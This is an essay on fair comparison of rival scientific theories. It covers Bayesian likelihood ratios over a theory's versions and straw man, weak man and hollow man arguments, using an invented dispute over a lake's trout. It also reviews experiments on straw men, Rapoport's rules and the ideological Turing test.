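# Fair Comparison of Rival Theories: Straw Men, Idealised Theories and Mismatched Evidence

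## What goes into a comparison of two theories

Two theories are rivals when they answer the same question and cannot both be right. Ptolemy's astronomy, with a motionless earth at the centre, and Copernicus's, with the earth circling the sun, were rivals. So were the theories that light is a stream of particles and that it is a wave. Philosophers, statisticians and historians have long studied how people choose between such theories and how they should, and much of that work concerns the evidence. Fair comparison is the narrower question of whether the two theories were compared on equal terms. A verdict can be wrong even when every fact behind it is correct, because someone compared a good form of one theory with a poor form of the other, or counted the difficulties of only one.

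### Why a theory needs a rival

A theory yields predictions only together with further assumptions, about the instruments and about what else exists, so a failed prediction is not enough to reject the theory. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point in the early twentieth century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with two planets. Newton's mechanics gave the wrong orbit for Uranus. Astronomers kept the mechanics, gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, and in 1846 found Neptune. They also proposed an extra planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury's closest point to the sun drifts slightly faster than Newton's mechanics predicts. No one found Vulcan, and the drift had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general relativity.

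A failed prediction means rather little until another explanation does better. Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, finds this view even in the later writings of Karl Popper, who is usually associated with the idea that a single contrary observation can refute a theory. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, gives a more mathematical reason for it. To calculate how probable a theory is on its own, we need to know how probable the evidence would be if the theory were false. No one can put a number on that, because it depends on every other possible theory, including those nobody has thought of yet. We don't need that number to compare two stated theories.

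In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn lists five standard criteria scientists use to choose between theories. A theory should be accurate, meaning that its consequences agree with existing observations. It should be consistent, both internally and with accepted theories in neighbouring fields. It should have broad scope, applying well beyond the facts that prompted it. It should be simple, bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise look unconnected. Finally, it should be fruitful, leading to the discovery of new phenomena or of new relations among known ones.

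Kuhn's main point is that this list does not settle arguments. Copernicus's theory was simpler than Ptolemy's in the sense that it needed one circle per planet, rather than two, to explain the broad features of planetary motion. But an astronomer who had to compute where Mars would be next month did about the same amount of work with either theory. Rival theories can also be accurate about different things. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions. The older phlogiston theory, on which burning releases a special substance, explained little about weights but could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. McMullin, in *Rationality and Paradigm Change in Science*, takes Kuhn's criteria to guide a choice without dictating it, as values do. John Norton, in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, objects to calling them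 values, because people choose their values freely and two people can hold contrary values without either being mistaken. The objection matters for fairness because a comparison is worthless if anyone may pick the criterion, or the sense of it, after seeing which theory it favours.

### The odds form of Bayes' theorem

Probability theory gives the comparison a definite shape. Call the theories A and B and the evidence E, and read P(E | A) as "the probability of E if A is true". Then:

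P(A | E) / P(B | E) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

The term on the left is the posterior odds, which is how many times more probable A is than B given the evidence. The first term on the right is the prior odds, which is the same comparison before the evidence. The last term is the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if A is true, divided by how probable it is if B is true. The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. All of these probabilities assume some shared background knowledge, and Salmon admits that rival camps may not share it.

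A theory can have a high likelihood ratio in its favour and still be improbable if its prior odds are low. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022) gives the example of a disease that half a percent of people have, and a test that comes out positive for 99 percent of the sick and 2 percent of the healthy. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 50 in favour of illness, but the posterior odds are only 1 to 4 because the disease is so rare.

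Salmon fits several of Kuhn's criteria into this formula. Simplicity and consistency affect the prior odds, since they are the sort of thing scientists mean when they call an untested idea plausible. Fruitfulness bears partly on the prior odds and partly on the evidence, since a theory gains support when it correctly predicts something that nobody expected. He leaves out scope because a broader theory gives more information, but its breadth doesn't make it more probable. The likelihood ratio is much older than this debate. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) traces it to Johann Lambert in 1760, and Alan Turing used it in the Second World War to infer letters in messages enciphered with the Enigma machine.

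### Theories come in versions

Turing was comparing simple hypotheses, each naming a single letter. A scientific theory is usually a family of hypotheses, which can differ in how plausible they are and how well they fit the evidence. If the earth travels round the sun, the nearer stars should appear to shift a little over the year, but in the sixteenth century no one could detect any shift. Copernicans could reply that the stars are so far away that the shift is too small to see. With that addition the theory fitted the observation perfectly, but, as Salmon points out, the addition looked far-fetched at the time. The version of Copernicus's theory that fitted well was therefore less plausible than the version that fitted badly.

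The likelihood of such a theory is a weighted average over its versions:

P(E | B) = w₁ × P(E | B₁) + w₂ × P(E | B₂) + …

Each weight is the probability of that version, supposing that B is true in some version or other, and the weights add up to 1. They have to be the weights from before the evidence came in. Suppose a rival theory has three versions:

| Version of the rival | Weight | Probability it gives the evidence | Weight × probability |
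|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Whole theory | 1.0 | | 0.40 |

Suppose also that a critic's own theory gives the evidence a probability of 0.40. The likelihood ratio between the two theories is then 1, so the evidence favours neither. If the critic compares that theory with the rival's third version alone, the ratio is 0.40 to 0.05, and the evidence appears to favour the critic's theory by 8 to 1. Against the first version alone, the ratio is 0.40 to 0.60, and the evidence appears to favour the rival by 3 to 2. Both ratios are correct, but each applies to a single version and not to the rival theory as a whole. The evidence does count against the third version, whose weight within the rival theory drops from 0.2 to 0.025.

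Comparing the best version of each theory treats both sides alike, but it can be biased. Nuclear TALENT's *Bayesian model selection* explains that when one theory has an extra adjustable quantity, comparing best fits can only favour it. Mercury's orbit shows how much this can matter. Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, use the 1920s figure for the orbit's unexplained drift, 41.6 seconds of arc per century, give or take about 2. General relativity predicted 42.9, with nothing to adjust. Newton's defenders had proposed several repairs (Vulcan, a ring of matter round the sun, a slightly flattened sun, a small change to the law of gravity), each with a quantity they could set to suit the data. Jefferys and Berger treat the repairs as one "fudged" theory whose versions spread in a bell curve around zero drift. Averaged over that curve, the fudged theory gives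 the observation a probability density of 0.0056, against 0.16 for Einstein's, so the evidence favours Einstein 28.6 to 1. A Newtonian version tuned to exactly 41.6 would give a density of 0.20 and appear to beat Einstein 5 to 4.

The choice of weights is open to dispute and can change the result. In the three-version example, a critic who gave the versions weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 would lower the rival's average to 0.235 and win 1.7 to 1 without any new evidence. Jefferys and Berger face the same problem because they chose the width of their bell curve by rough judgement, so they also try other choices. Einstein's theory wins by at least 27 to 1 with a bell curve of any width, and by at least 15 to 1 with any distribution that is symmetric about zero and falls away on both sides. Varying the weights in this way is a good response to disputes about them, though the results of many comparisons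 will not hold up as well.

Costa gets a far larger ratio for what looks like the same comparison. Using a more precise measurement, 43 seconds with an error of about half a second, he first finds general relativity ahead of Newton-plus-Vulcan by about 400 to 1. He then adds the decades of observation that found no such planet, and the ratio rises to about 6 × 10¹⁷ to 1. Costa presents this as the elimination of Newton's theory, but strictly it eliminates only one version. Failing to find a planet does not show whether the sun is flattened, so astronomers needed separate evidence against the other repairs to Newton's theory, and Jefferys and Berger note that they had some.

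### Four mismatches and a matching rule

A mismatch of version makes a comparison unfair by replacing one theory's average in the formula with the figure for a single version of that theory, as in the 8 to 1 victory above. The best-known case is the straw man, in which a critic refutes a distorted, weaker version of an opponent's view instead of the real one.

The assumptions added to two theories can idealise one more than the other. To idealise is to deliberately leave out known obstacles or costs. Suppose the supporters of one theory calculate its likelihood as if instruments never drifted and subjects always followed instructions, but allow for all the usual problems when they calculate the rival's. The first likelihood then belongs to a version of their theory that deserves hardly any weight. The economist Harold Demsetz used the term "nirvana approach" for a comparison with the same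 fault, in which an existing arrangement is judged against an ideal instead of a real alternative.

The formula treats E as settled, but other people have tested, replicated and criticised some results more than others. If an unreplicated finding could easily have occurred by chance under either theory, its likelihood ratio should be close to 1, however impressive the finding would be if it held up. Theories also differ in age. According to Kuhn, Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Before then, a scientist could reasonably have thought Copernicus's theory worth pursuing without accepting it as the better supported.

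The last mismatch, of effort or scrutiny, is harder to spot because it affects what is available to put into the formula. Costa's ratio was 400 to 1 before the failed searches for Vulcan and 6 × 10¹⁷ to 1 after them. If nobody had looked, Newton-plus-Vulcan would have kept a much better record without being any more true. Similarly, a theory with many well-funded supporters tends to collect more rescuing versions and more favourable experiments than one with few.

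The remedy is to treat both theories alike in each of these respects. A critic who averages over the versions of one theory should do the same for the other, and one who counts practical obstacles against the first should count them against the second. The critic should also discount preliminary findings equally, whichever theory they support, and search equally hard for each theory's faults and for ways round them. Equal treatment still allows a critic to judge a theory unlikely to be true if it has failed many fair tests.

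### Theories nobody has thought of

Even a perfectly matched comparison shows only which of two theories is better, and both may be wrong. John Stuart Mill warned in *A System of Logic* that besides two hypotheses that fit the facts, there are "probably a thousand more which are equally possible" but which our minds are not equipped to conceive. Duhem asked of light, which might be particles or waves: "is it forbidden to be anything else at all?"

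The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* shows that a theory's probability among the listed candidates is an upper limit on its overall probability, which can be much lower. The philosopher Abner Shimony used the name "catchall" for the hypothesis that every listed theory is false, and recommended giving it a fairly high prior because experience shows that science is difficult. Suppose two theories start at 10 percent each and the catchall at 80 percent. If the evidence has a probability of 0.4 on the first theory and 0.004 on the second, the first becomes 100 times as probable as the second. No one can really know how probable the evidence is on the catchall, but if that were also 0.4, the first theory's probability would rise to only about 11 percent.

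In 1831 the physicist David Brewster granted that the wave theory of light had explained and predicted more than any other theory, but he still thought it false. One of his reasons was that certain gases remove very narrow bands of colour from sunlight while letting the neighbouring colours through. Wave theorists could not explain this, and neither could Brewster, who preferred the particle theory. Salmon observes that, in hindsight, the catchall (the hypothesis that neither theory was true) looked very strong at this point. The missing bands were among the problems about atoms that helped overturn classical physics around 1900.

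The philosopher Kyle Stanford thinks this should worry anyone who holds a well-supported theory today quite a lot. He argues from the historical record that scientists in nearly every field have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that their own evidence supported just as well, and that today's scientists are probably in the same position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on underdetermination cites in response a reply that Philip Kitcher had made to a related worry, that someone must produce the rival explanation before we can see whether it is serious. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* makes the practical objection that a general duty to treat the best theories as mere instruments could disrupt the working of science, partly because it is unclear which fields Stanford's argument covers. Stanford concedes that history gives fallible evidence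 here, not proof. His argument seems strong enough to show that we can't conclude a theory is true only because it beat its rivals, but it doesn't undermine the comparison itself. A physicist in 1850 would have been right to say that the wave theory of light had beaten the particle theory, but wrong to conclude that light must therefore be a wave in an invisible ether.

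## Attacking a weaker version of a rival theory

In the calculation above, a critic who considered only the worst-fitting version of a rival theory appeared to win by 8 to 1, although the evidence favoured neither side. Most critics never do such a calculation. They describe the rival theory in a sentence or two, find a fault in that description, and treat the theory as refuted. A poor description therefore makes the comparison unreliable.

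Logic textbooks call this error a straw man, and Walton's *The straw man fallacy* describes it as a modern addition to their lists of fallacies. *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy* (Oswald and Lewiński, 2014) notes that critics can misrepresent a position in various ways. The obvious one is to distort it. *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (Talisse and Aikin, 2006) pointed out another, which is to choose a weak opponent and so misrepresent the state of the debate. Aikin and John Casey later added a third, which is to make up the opposing view, and their *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) illustrates all three. They call these the straw man, the weak man and the hollow man, although people also use "straw man" for all of them.

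### One dispute and three attacks

Suppose a lake has lost two thirds of its trout in thirty years, and two biologists disagree about the main cause. Lind blames warmer summers, while Moreau blames fertiliser that rain washes into the lake from nearby farms. The fertiliser feeds algae. When the algae die and rot, they use up oxygen in the deep water where the trout spend the summer. Moreau claims that fertiliser caused most of the decline, for three reasons. Oxygen in the deep water has fallen over the same thirty years. Trout have declined much less in two neighbouring lakes that have warmed just as much but have no farms around them. Finally, the catches recorded in anglers' logbooks started to drop in the year when local farmers switched to a stronger fertiliser.

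Lind first attacks a straw man. He writes that Moreau thinks fertiliser explains the trout's whole decline, and objects that their numbers fell sharply in two hot, dry years when hardly any fertiliser reached the lake. This refutes the claim that fertiliser caused all of the decline, but Lind concludes that it didn't cause most of it either, which is what Moreau actually claimed. If fertiliser caused most of the decline and heat caused the rest, we would expect a few years like those. The distortion can be as small as one word. In an example from *Don't Feed The Trolls*, one speaker reports a suggestion that a professional association amend its system of job interviews, and the other objects to abandoning the system.

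Lind can attack a weak man while quoting Moreau accurately, by answering only her weakest argument, the one based on the logbooks. He shows that the boat-hire business closed in the year she mentions. Anglers went out less often after that, so they would have caught fewer trout however many there were. Lind is right about this, and Moreau should drop the argument. But he then claims that the case for fertiliser has failed, without mentioning her evidence about oxygen or the other lakes.

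We can use likelihood ratios to measure how far Lind has overreached. Suppose the oxygen records are 6 times as probable on Moreau's theory as on his, the comparison with the other lakes 4 times, and the logbooks 1.5 times. If the three pieces of evidence are independent, we can multiply these ratios to get 36 to 1 in Moreau's favour. Lind's point about the boats reduces the ratio for the logbooks to 1, so the evidence still favours her theory by 24 to 1, but he writes as though it no longer favoured either theory.

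A weak man can also be a particular supporter of the rival theory. Lind might have quoted a local campaigner who believes that fertiliser poisons trout directly, shown that it doesn't at the concentrations in the lake, and presented the campaigner as typical of Moreau's side. Bloggers have called this "nut picking" when the critic searches comment threads for the silliest opponent.

A hollow man argument attacks a view that no one holds. "Some say that fish don't care how warm the water is," Lind writes, and he cites decades of experiments in which trout sickened in warm water. The experiments are sound and would refute that view, but no one holds it, least of all Moreau. Lind's readers conclude that people who doubt the warming theory are ignorant of basic biology and not worth answering. Aikin and Casey treat the phrase "some say" as the sign of a hollow man, since a critic who names nobody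 can't easily be accused of lying about them. Their example is a 2012 column in which Peggy Noonan of the *Wall Street Journal* described the private reasoning of "some left-wing men" who supposedly think that backing abortion rights entitles them to insult women.

### Comparing the attack with the original

Everything Lind says about dry years, boats and trout in warm water is true. Stevens (2021), in *Fooling the Victim*, explains that nothing in a straw man need be fallacious by itself, and that the fault becomes visible only when someone compares the critic's account with a more accurate account of what the opponent said. Aikin and Casey (2017), in *Straw man*, likewise hold that detecting a misrepresentation requires knowing the correct representation. A journal reviewer who reads Lind's paper but not Moreau's could therefore check every measurement in it and still miss the error.

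The argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst turned this comparison into a rule. Their theory, pragma-dialectics, treats an argument as a discussion in which two parties try to resolve a difference of opinion, and it counts any move that breaks the rules of that discussion as a fallacy. *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (Younis, 2026) gives the third of these rules, the standpoint rule, which prohibits attacks on "a standpoint that has not actually been put forward by the other party". The rule is needed because, if Lind attacks something that Moreau never claimed, nothing he establishes can settle their disagreement. The rule mentions only standpoints, but other scholars have extended it to the arguments people give for them.

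Lind's straw man and hollow man both break the standpoint rule. His weak man doesn't, because Moreau did make the argument about the logbooks. Checking his quotation against her paper would only show that it is accurate. To catch a weak man, the reader has to look at what else Moreau said and check whether Lind concludes more than his refutation supports. So the standpoint rule needs a second rule alongside it, that a critic who has refuted one argument may claim to have refuted only that argument.

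It isn't always clear what the other party claimed, either. Stevens borrows two examples from Lewiński. In the first, a diner complains that the food was "pretty bland, and expensive for that", and a friend plainly distorts the complaint by replying that he didn't find it inedible. In the second, a job candidate says she has written a number of books, and an interviewer says she has written only one. They may disagree about whether an edited collection counts as a book, in which case neither has misrepresented the other. Moreau's "most of the decline" could be misunderstood in a similar way, since it could mean most of the missing fish or most of the bad years.

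How hard a critic must work to find the intended meaning depends on the occasion. Walton thinks we should judge what speakers have committed themselves to by the type of conversation they were supposed to be having. Stevens reports Lewiński's view that the same reading of someone's words can be a straw man in a setting that demands charitable interpretation and acceptable in one where nobody can expect it. Someone writing a scientific review has months to read Moreau's papers, and so has much less excuse for misreading her than someone answering her in a live debate.

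Stevens argues that people don't always notice when a critic distorts their view. Most writers on the straw man assume that they do, and conclude that critics use it to impress an audience. Stevens imagines a woman in the early 1970s who leaves her job because of sexual harassment, before that term was available. Her father, who depends on her income, hears her confused account and replies that there are annoying people in every workplace. The woman can't say what is wrong with this version of her story, so she accepts it and asks for her job back. Her father has probably misunderstood her in good faith, but Stevens still counts his reply as a straw man.

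She thinks people who have forgotten the reasoning behind a long-held belief are vulnerable in the same way. That must include many scientists. If Moreau ruled out warming twenty years ago and no longer remembers exactly how, she may accept a poor reconstruction of her argument and then concede that it fails. Moreau's published papers are a better check on Lind's description than her agreement with it.

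### How readers react to a straw man

Experiments on the straw man are few and recent. The psychologist George Bizer and two colleagues ran some of the first in 2009. They asked people to choose between two invented candidates for public office after reading a statement from each. In some versions, one of the statements contained a straw man. Some participants were told that the office was in their own state and others that it was in a distant one. The straw man made no difference over the whole sample, but it helped the candidate who used it when the office was far away and the choice mattered little to the participants. According to Younis, it also worked better on people who like to make up their minds quickly. Bizer's group concluded that a straw man is more persuasive when people aren't inclined to think carefully about the message.

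*What makes a straw man acceptable?* (Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald, 2019) reports three experiments in French. Readers found a straw man more acceptable when it distorted the speaker's argument than when it distorted the conclusion the argument was meant to support. They also accepted it more readily when it echoed something the speaker had said explicitly than when it drew on something implied. For example, if a speaker says that children bring "a lot of financial charges", the distortion "financial ruin" stays close to the original wording, while "it is only about the money" does not.

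The remaining experiment concerned the word *puisque*, roughly "since", which French speakers use to attribute a reason to someone else. Readers were less willing to accept a straw man that began with *puisque* than one that had no linking word. The researchers think the word alerts readers that the speaker may be misrepresenting someone. They found the effect again with new readers, whose agreement with the speaker averaged 3.3 on a six-point scale when he distorted the other person's reason and 4.3 when he restated it faithfully. Averaged over distorted and faithful replies, adding *puisque* lowered agreement from 3.92 to 3.68. The word may therefore make readers warier of replies in general, without helping them much to tell fair ones from unfair ones.

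A further difficulty with the French dialogues is that a distorted reply can still agree with much of what the first speaker said. In the example the researchers give, Barbara calls for more support for young parents because children are expensive. Alexandre's distorted reply is that the family allowance should go up, since it is only about the money. He caricatures her reason but proposes more or less what she wanted. Schumann (2022), in *Do People Perceive the Disagreement in Straw Man Fallacies?*, gave the same set of dialogues to 75 readers and asked how far Alexandre agreed with Barbara's reason. The average was 4.04 out of 6 after a distorted reply and 4.65 after a faithful one. Readers noticed the disagreement but also saw a lot of agreement, and if many of the dialogues resemble this one, they were probably right.

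People's politics can affect their judgement of an argument far more than the presence of a straw man does. In *Fallacies and biases*, Seremeta, Flecken and Andone (2024) showed 30 short political exchanges to 20 left-leaning volunteers and asked them to rate the quality of each argument from 1 to 10, leaving their own opinions aside. In 20 of the exchanges, the second speaker used a straw man, such as answering a plea to do more for refugees by saying that we can't let in "anyone and everyone" without checks. Replies containing a straw man scored 0.85 points lower than the others, while left-wing replies scored 3.66 points higher than right-wing ones.

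When asked to explain their ratings, the volunteers mentioned the misrepresentation in fewer than half of the cases, and they were no better at spotting it in right-wing replies than in left-wing ones. The sample was small, with twenty people recruited through personal contacts. The exchanges with and without straw men also covered different topics, which may account for some of the 0.85 points. The gap between left-wing and right-wing replies is too wide to explain that way.

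Younis ran the largest and most careful of these studies, which consists of three experiments with 200 people in each, and registered the predictions in advance. Participants read six dialogues about which of two charities should receive a donation. Speaker A gave two arguments for one charity. Speaker B then restated those arguments accurately, misrepresented them or didn't mention them, before giving the same argument for the other charity in all three conditions. The accurate and inaccurate restatements had the same number of words. Each participant saw every condition, but never two versions of one dialogue.

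The three experiments differed only in what participants rated. They rated how trustworthy speaker B seemed in the first, how reasonable the reply was in the second, and how persuasive it was and which charity they would choose in the third. All the scales had seven points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| What participants rated | Accurate restatement minus misrepresentation | No restatement minus misrepresentation | Accurate restatement minus none |
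|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 0.39* | 0.35* | 0.04 |
| Reasonableness | 0.74* | 0.67* | 0.07 |
| Agreement and persuasiveness | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.17 |
| Choice of speaker B's charity | 0.00 | −0.11 | 0.11 |

Speakers who misrepresented their opponent seemed less trustworthy and much less reasonable, but they were about as persuasive as the others. Younis suggests that participants judged the case for the charity on its merits, which were the same every time, and judged the speaker's conduct separately. The experiment can't rule out a small effect on persuasion, since the margins of error allow for a loss or gain of up to about a third of a point.

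Accurate restatement did no better than saying nothing about the other side, although Younis had predicted that it would make the speaker seem more trustworthy. This may be because speaker B restated A's arguments without answering them. Earlier research on persuasion found that mentioning opposing arguments makes a speaker more credible only if the speaker also rebuts them. Another possible reason is that the faithful restatements didn't seem very accurate. In a preliminary test, 81 people rated their accuracy at 4.88 out of 7, not far above the midpoint, against 2.54 for the distorted ones. Participants were also bystanders, whereas much of the claimed benefit of fair restatement is its effect on the opponent.

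We can't conclude much from this about disputes between experts. Younis's participants saw the original argument and the reply together, and each was only a few lines long. The reader of a scientific review would have to find the original paper and perhaps read forty pages of it, so a distortion ought to be much easier to miss. But specialists often know the original already, and may remember for years who misquoted them. We can't tell from the experiments which of these matters more. The experiments by Schumann, Seremeta and Younis also tested only distortion, so we don't know whether readers would notice a weak man, which is harder to catch even when they have both texts.

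None of these researchers measured whether a misrepresentation leads people to the wrong verdict, which is the most important question for a fair comparison. Participants said whom they trusted and which charity they preferred, and neither question had a correct answer. Researchers might test this better by taking a scientific dispute that later evidence has settled, giving readers fair or distorted summaries of what each side knew at the time, and counting how many pick the right theory.

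### When a weak version deserves an answer

There are good reasons to answer weak arguments. Aikin and Casey think that clearing away a bad argument can help a discussion, especially when the argument has many supporters and takes up time that better ones need. In one of their examples in *Don't Feed The Trolls*, two people are discussing the case against gay marriage, and one mentions a blogger who argued that if it were allowed, nothing would stop him from marrying his box turtle. She doesn't suggest that this is her opponents' best argument. Aikin and Casey count a weak man as a fallacy when the critic uses it to end the discussion too early and to cast unfair doubt on the opponent's competence.

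The second of those conditions seems unnecessary when the question is which of two theories is true. Lind's claim that the case for fertiliser had collapsed along with the logbooks would be just as wrong even if he were polite about Moreau.

Suppose a campaign group has sent every household near the lake a leaflet saying that fertiliser poisons trout, and the council is about to vote on a ban for that reason. Lind would help the council by showing that the leaflet is mistaken, even though no biologist believes it. He should say that he is answering the leaflet and that Moreau has a different theory, which he hasn't addressed. Widespread belief in the leaflet makes it more important to correct, but many people can believe something implausible, so their number adds no weight to the leaflet's version when comparing theories about what happened to the trout.

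Critics who answer only popular versions of a theory can mislead people even if they label each version correctly. Someone who has read six refutations of bad arguments for the fertiliser theory, and never a good argument for it, will tend to assume that there are no good ones. Teachers can mislead students in the same way. The philosopher Brian Ribeiro, in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008), considers whether he and his colleagues sometimes commit the selection form of the fallacy in their ordinary teaching. Teachers may choose a weak opponent because the text is historically important, easy to teach or available. None of these is a bad reason, but students need to hear that stronger opponents exist.

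### When the other side disagrees with itself

Suppose Moreau now has two allies. Adeyemi thinks fertiliser caused about half of the decline and warming the other half. Tran thinks farms caused most of it, but through pesticides that wash into the lake along with the fertiliser. A critic who wants to assess "the farm theory" now has to decide what that theory claims.

The safest target for Lind is a claim that all three accept, such as that something from the farms did at least half of the damage. If he discovered that the two lakes without farms had lost just as many trout after all, he would have evidence against all three. Evidence that pesticide levels are too low to harm fish counts only against Tran, and Lind should name Tran when he presents it. Naming people also makes his description easy to check, unlike writing "supporters of the farm theory believe". To judge the farm theory as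 a whole, he has to weigh each version, as in the earlier calculation.

Accurate quotations from different people can be combined to misrepresent what they believe. Lind could take "most" from Moreau's account of fertiliser and "half" from Adeyemi's, and accuse the camp of contradicting itself, though each of them is consistent. Or he could combine Tran's pesticides with Adeyemi's "half" and attack the claim that pesticides caused half of the decline. That would be a hollow man, since none of the three believes it. Their disagreement still matters to the comparison. Moreau and Tran can't both be right about the main cause, so any probability we give to the farm theory has to be divided between their versions of it.

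Supporters of a theory who disagree among themselves can also be unfair to its critics. Each time Lind refutes one version, someone can call it a straw man that no serious supporter ever held. He can answer by citing a supporter who did. If Moreau wrote in an early paper that fertiliser explained the entire decline, and changed this to "most" only after Lind brought up the dry years, then he described her view correctly and his objection succeeded. She is free to revise her theory, and he should then argue against the revised version, but she can't fairly accuse him of misrepresenting a view she hadn't yet adopted.

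## Stating a rival's view fairly, and the error of improving it

Lind could avoid most of these quarrels by writing down what Moreau thinks, and checking it with her, before he criticises it. People often advise critics to go further and answer a steel man, the strongest version of an opponent's view they can construct. But reporting someone's view, making sense of an unclear passage and building the best case for a conclusion are different tasks, and people trying to be fair often do one when they need another.

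### Reporting, interpreting and building

What Moreau believes is a question of fact. If her argument from the logbooks is bad, an accurate report of her case includes that bad argument. Lind needs an accurate report when he judges her reasoning, for example as a reviewer of her paper.

Where Moreau's words are unclear, Lind has to interpret them. Suppose she writes that trout "cannot live" in the deep water after July, though her own tables show a few there in August. The principle of charity is the advice to read an unclear passage in the way that makes most sense of it, so Lind should take her to mean that few trout can live there. This reading is probably also accurate, because a competent biologist is unlikely to contradict her own tables. But if Moreau spends the next page arguing that no trout survive, she has made a mistake, and Lind would misreport her if he still took her to mean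 "few".

Lind can also look for the best case for the fertiliser theory, whoever makes it. For instance, mud from the lake bed might preserve a record of past algae, and Moreau may never have thought of sampling it. Anyone who wants to know what happened to the trout should look for the best case, since a true theory can have poor advocates. To judge the theory, Lind also needs accurate reports of what its supporters say, because these show which versions people hold and what evidence they have. To keep the comparison fair, he should look just as hard for better arguments on his own side.

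People use the word "charity" for all of these tasks, and for good manners too. In *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, Rob Bensinger (2022) argues that we should drop the word because it confuses being friendly with having accurate beliefs about other people. He would rather tell people to guard against thinking too badly of their opponents. He also points out that someone whose conclusion sounds absurd can easily defend it by calling the critic uncharitable, without offering a better reading.

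### Rapoport's rules

The best-known procedure for stating an opponent's view comes from the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. In *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960), he took up an idea of the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, that each side should state the other's position to the other's satisfaction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett restated Rapoport's advice from memory in a 2013 book, and the online article *Rapoport's Rules* reproduces his version, which has four steps:

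1. State your target's position so well that the target replies, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way."
2. List the points on which you agree, especially any that aren't widely accepted.
3. Mention anything you have learned from the target.
4. Only then begin to criticise.

Moreau would have caught Lind's straw man at the first step, since she never claimed that fertiliser explains the whole decline. She would probably also have noticed if he had left out the oxygen records. ANZSOG's *How to disagree* (2026), a brief for public servants on work by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, calls this rule the most important one for finding the truth.

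But Dennett asks for more than accuracy. He wants the author to wish she had put her view that way herself, and she may wish this because the restatement is better than what she wrote. If Lind credits Moreau with having allowed for the number of fishing trips, Moreau may gladly accept the credit even though she made no such allowance. Her approval shows only that she is willing to hold the improved view now.

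The list of agreements shows readers where the dispute lies. Lind and Moreau both accept that the deep water has lost oxygen, so they only need to argue about why. Rapoport's original advice was more demanding than Dennett's, because he wanted each side to describe the conditions under which the other is right. Moreau could do this by granting that heat explains the losses in the two dry years.

Saying what you have learned is mostly a courtesy, and a critic can satisfy the rule by naming something trivial. Still, if Lind has read all of Moreau's papers and can't name one thing he learned from them, he may not have read them very carefully. The last rule only requires him to follow the others before he criticises. After that, he can still refute the argument about the logbooks and announce that the whole theory has failed.

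Dennett was proudest of how he had treated Robert Kane, whose view of free will he rejected. Kane read the draft chapter and called its account of his view "extensive and generally fair". Other people Dennett criticised responded less warmly. Dennett admitted that he struggled to follow the rules, and he thought some people didn't deserve the effort.

In *The Ethics of Argument (with special reference to the Rapoport Rules)*, Sunstein (2026) suggests that following the rules may make readers trust a critic more and so accept more of what the critic says. Younis's experiments give this little support, since a faithful restatement earned no more trust than saying nothing about the other side. Sunstein also grants that some audiences prefer a fierce attack, and that a respectful preamble may be out of place when the target has made an obvious factual error or is arguing in bad faith.

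The rules more clearly benefit readers who are new to a dispute. In *Rapoport's First Rule and Efficient Reading*, Muehlhauser (2016) says that critics almost never follow the first rule, and that following it may often not be worth the effort. But he finds it very valuable when they do, because he spends a lot of time trying to form a quick impression of scientific and philosophical debates.

### The ideological Turing test

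In Rapoport's procedure, the target judges a text that the critic may have polished for months. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a harder test after Paul Krugman said that American liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Caplan's Econlib post (2011) adapts the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human, into an ideological version in which a critic tries to pass for a believer.

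Caplan, a libertarian, offered to enter a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, and whoever fooled more voters would win. Caplan added that a fair contest must compare one side's scholars with the other side's scholars, not its entertainers, and must match people from the same field.

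Lind could take the test by joining five biologists who accept the fertiliser theory. People who don't know which of the six is the critic would ask him questions he hadn't prepared for, so a memorised summary of Moreau's paper wouldn't help him much.

However, the judges may mark a writer down for reasons that have little to do with whether he understood the arguments. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, another libertarian, tried writing as a liberal soon after Caplan's post, and more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. In *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011), he attributed this partly to readers already knowing his real views and partly to his using little aggressive rhetoric.

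Researchers have since run simpler versions of the test. *The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) asked 600 people on opposite sides of disputes about veganism, Covid vaccines and Brexit to give three reasons for their own position and three that an opponent might give. A participant passed if people who held the opposing view agreed with the imitation reasons at least as much as with genuine ones. It found high levels of mutual understanding on all three topics. Participants who passed were less likely to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational.

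Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports a similar result from the United States. In 2019, 902 people wrote at least 100 words on why they were Democrats or Republicans, and about half were pretending. Another 746 people tried to pick out the fakes and did no better than chance, even with statements about their own party. Strong partisans were as good at pretending as moderates. The fakes did differ from the real statements, since a statistical model classified about 70 percent of them correctly.

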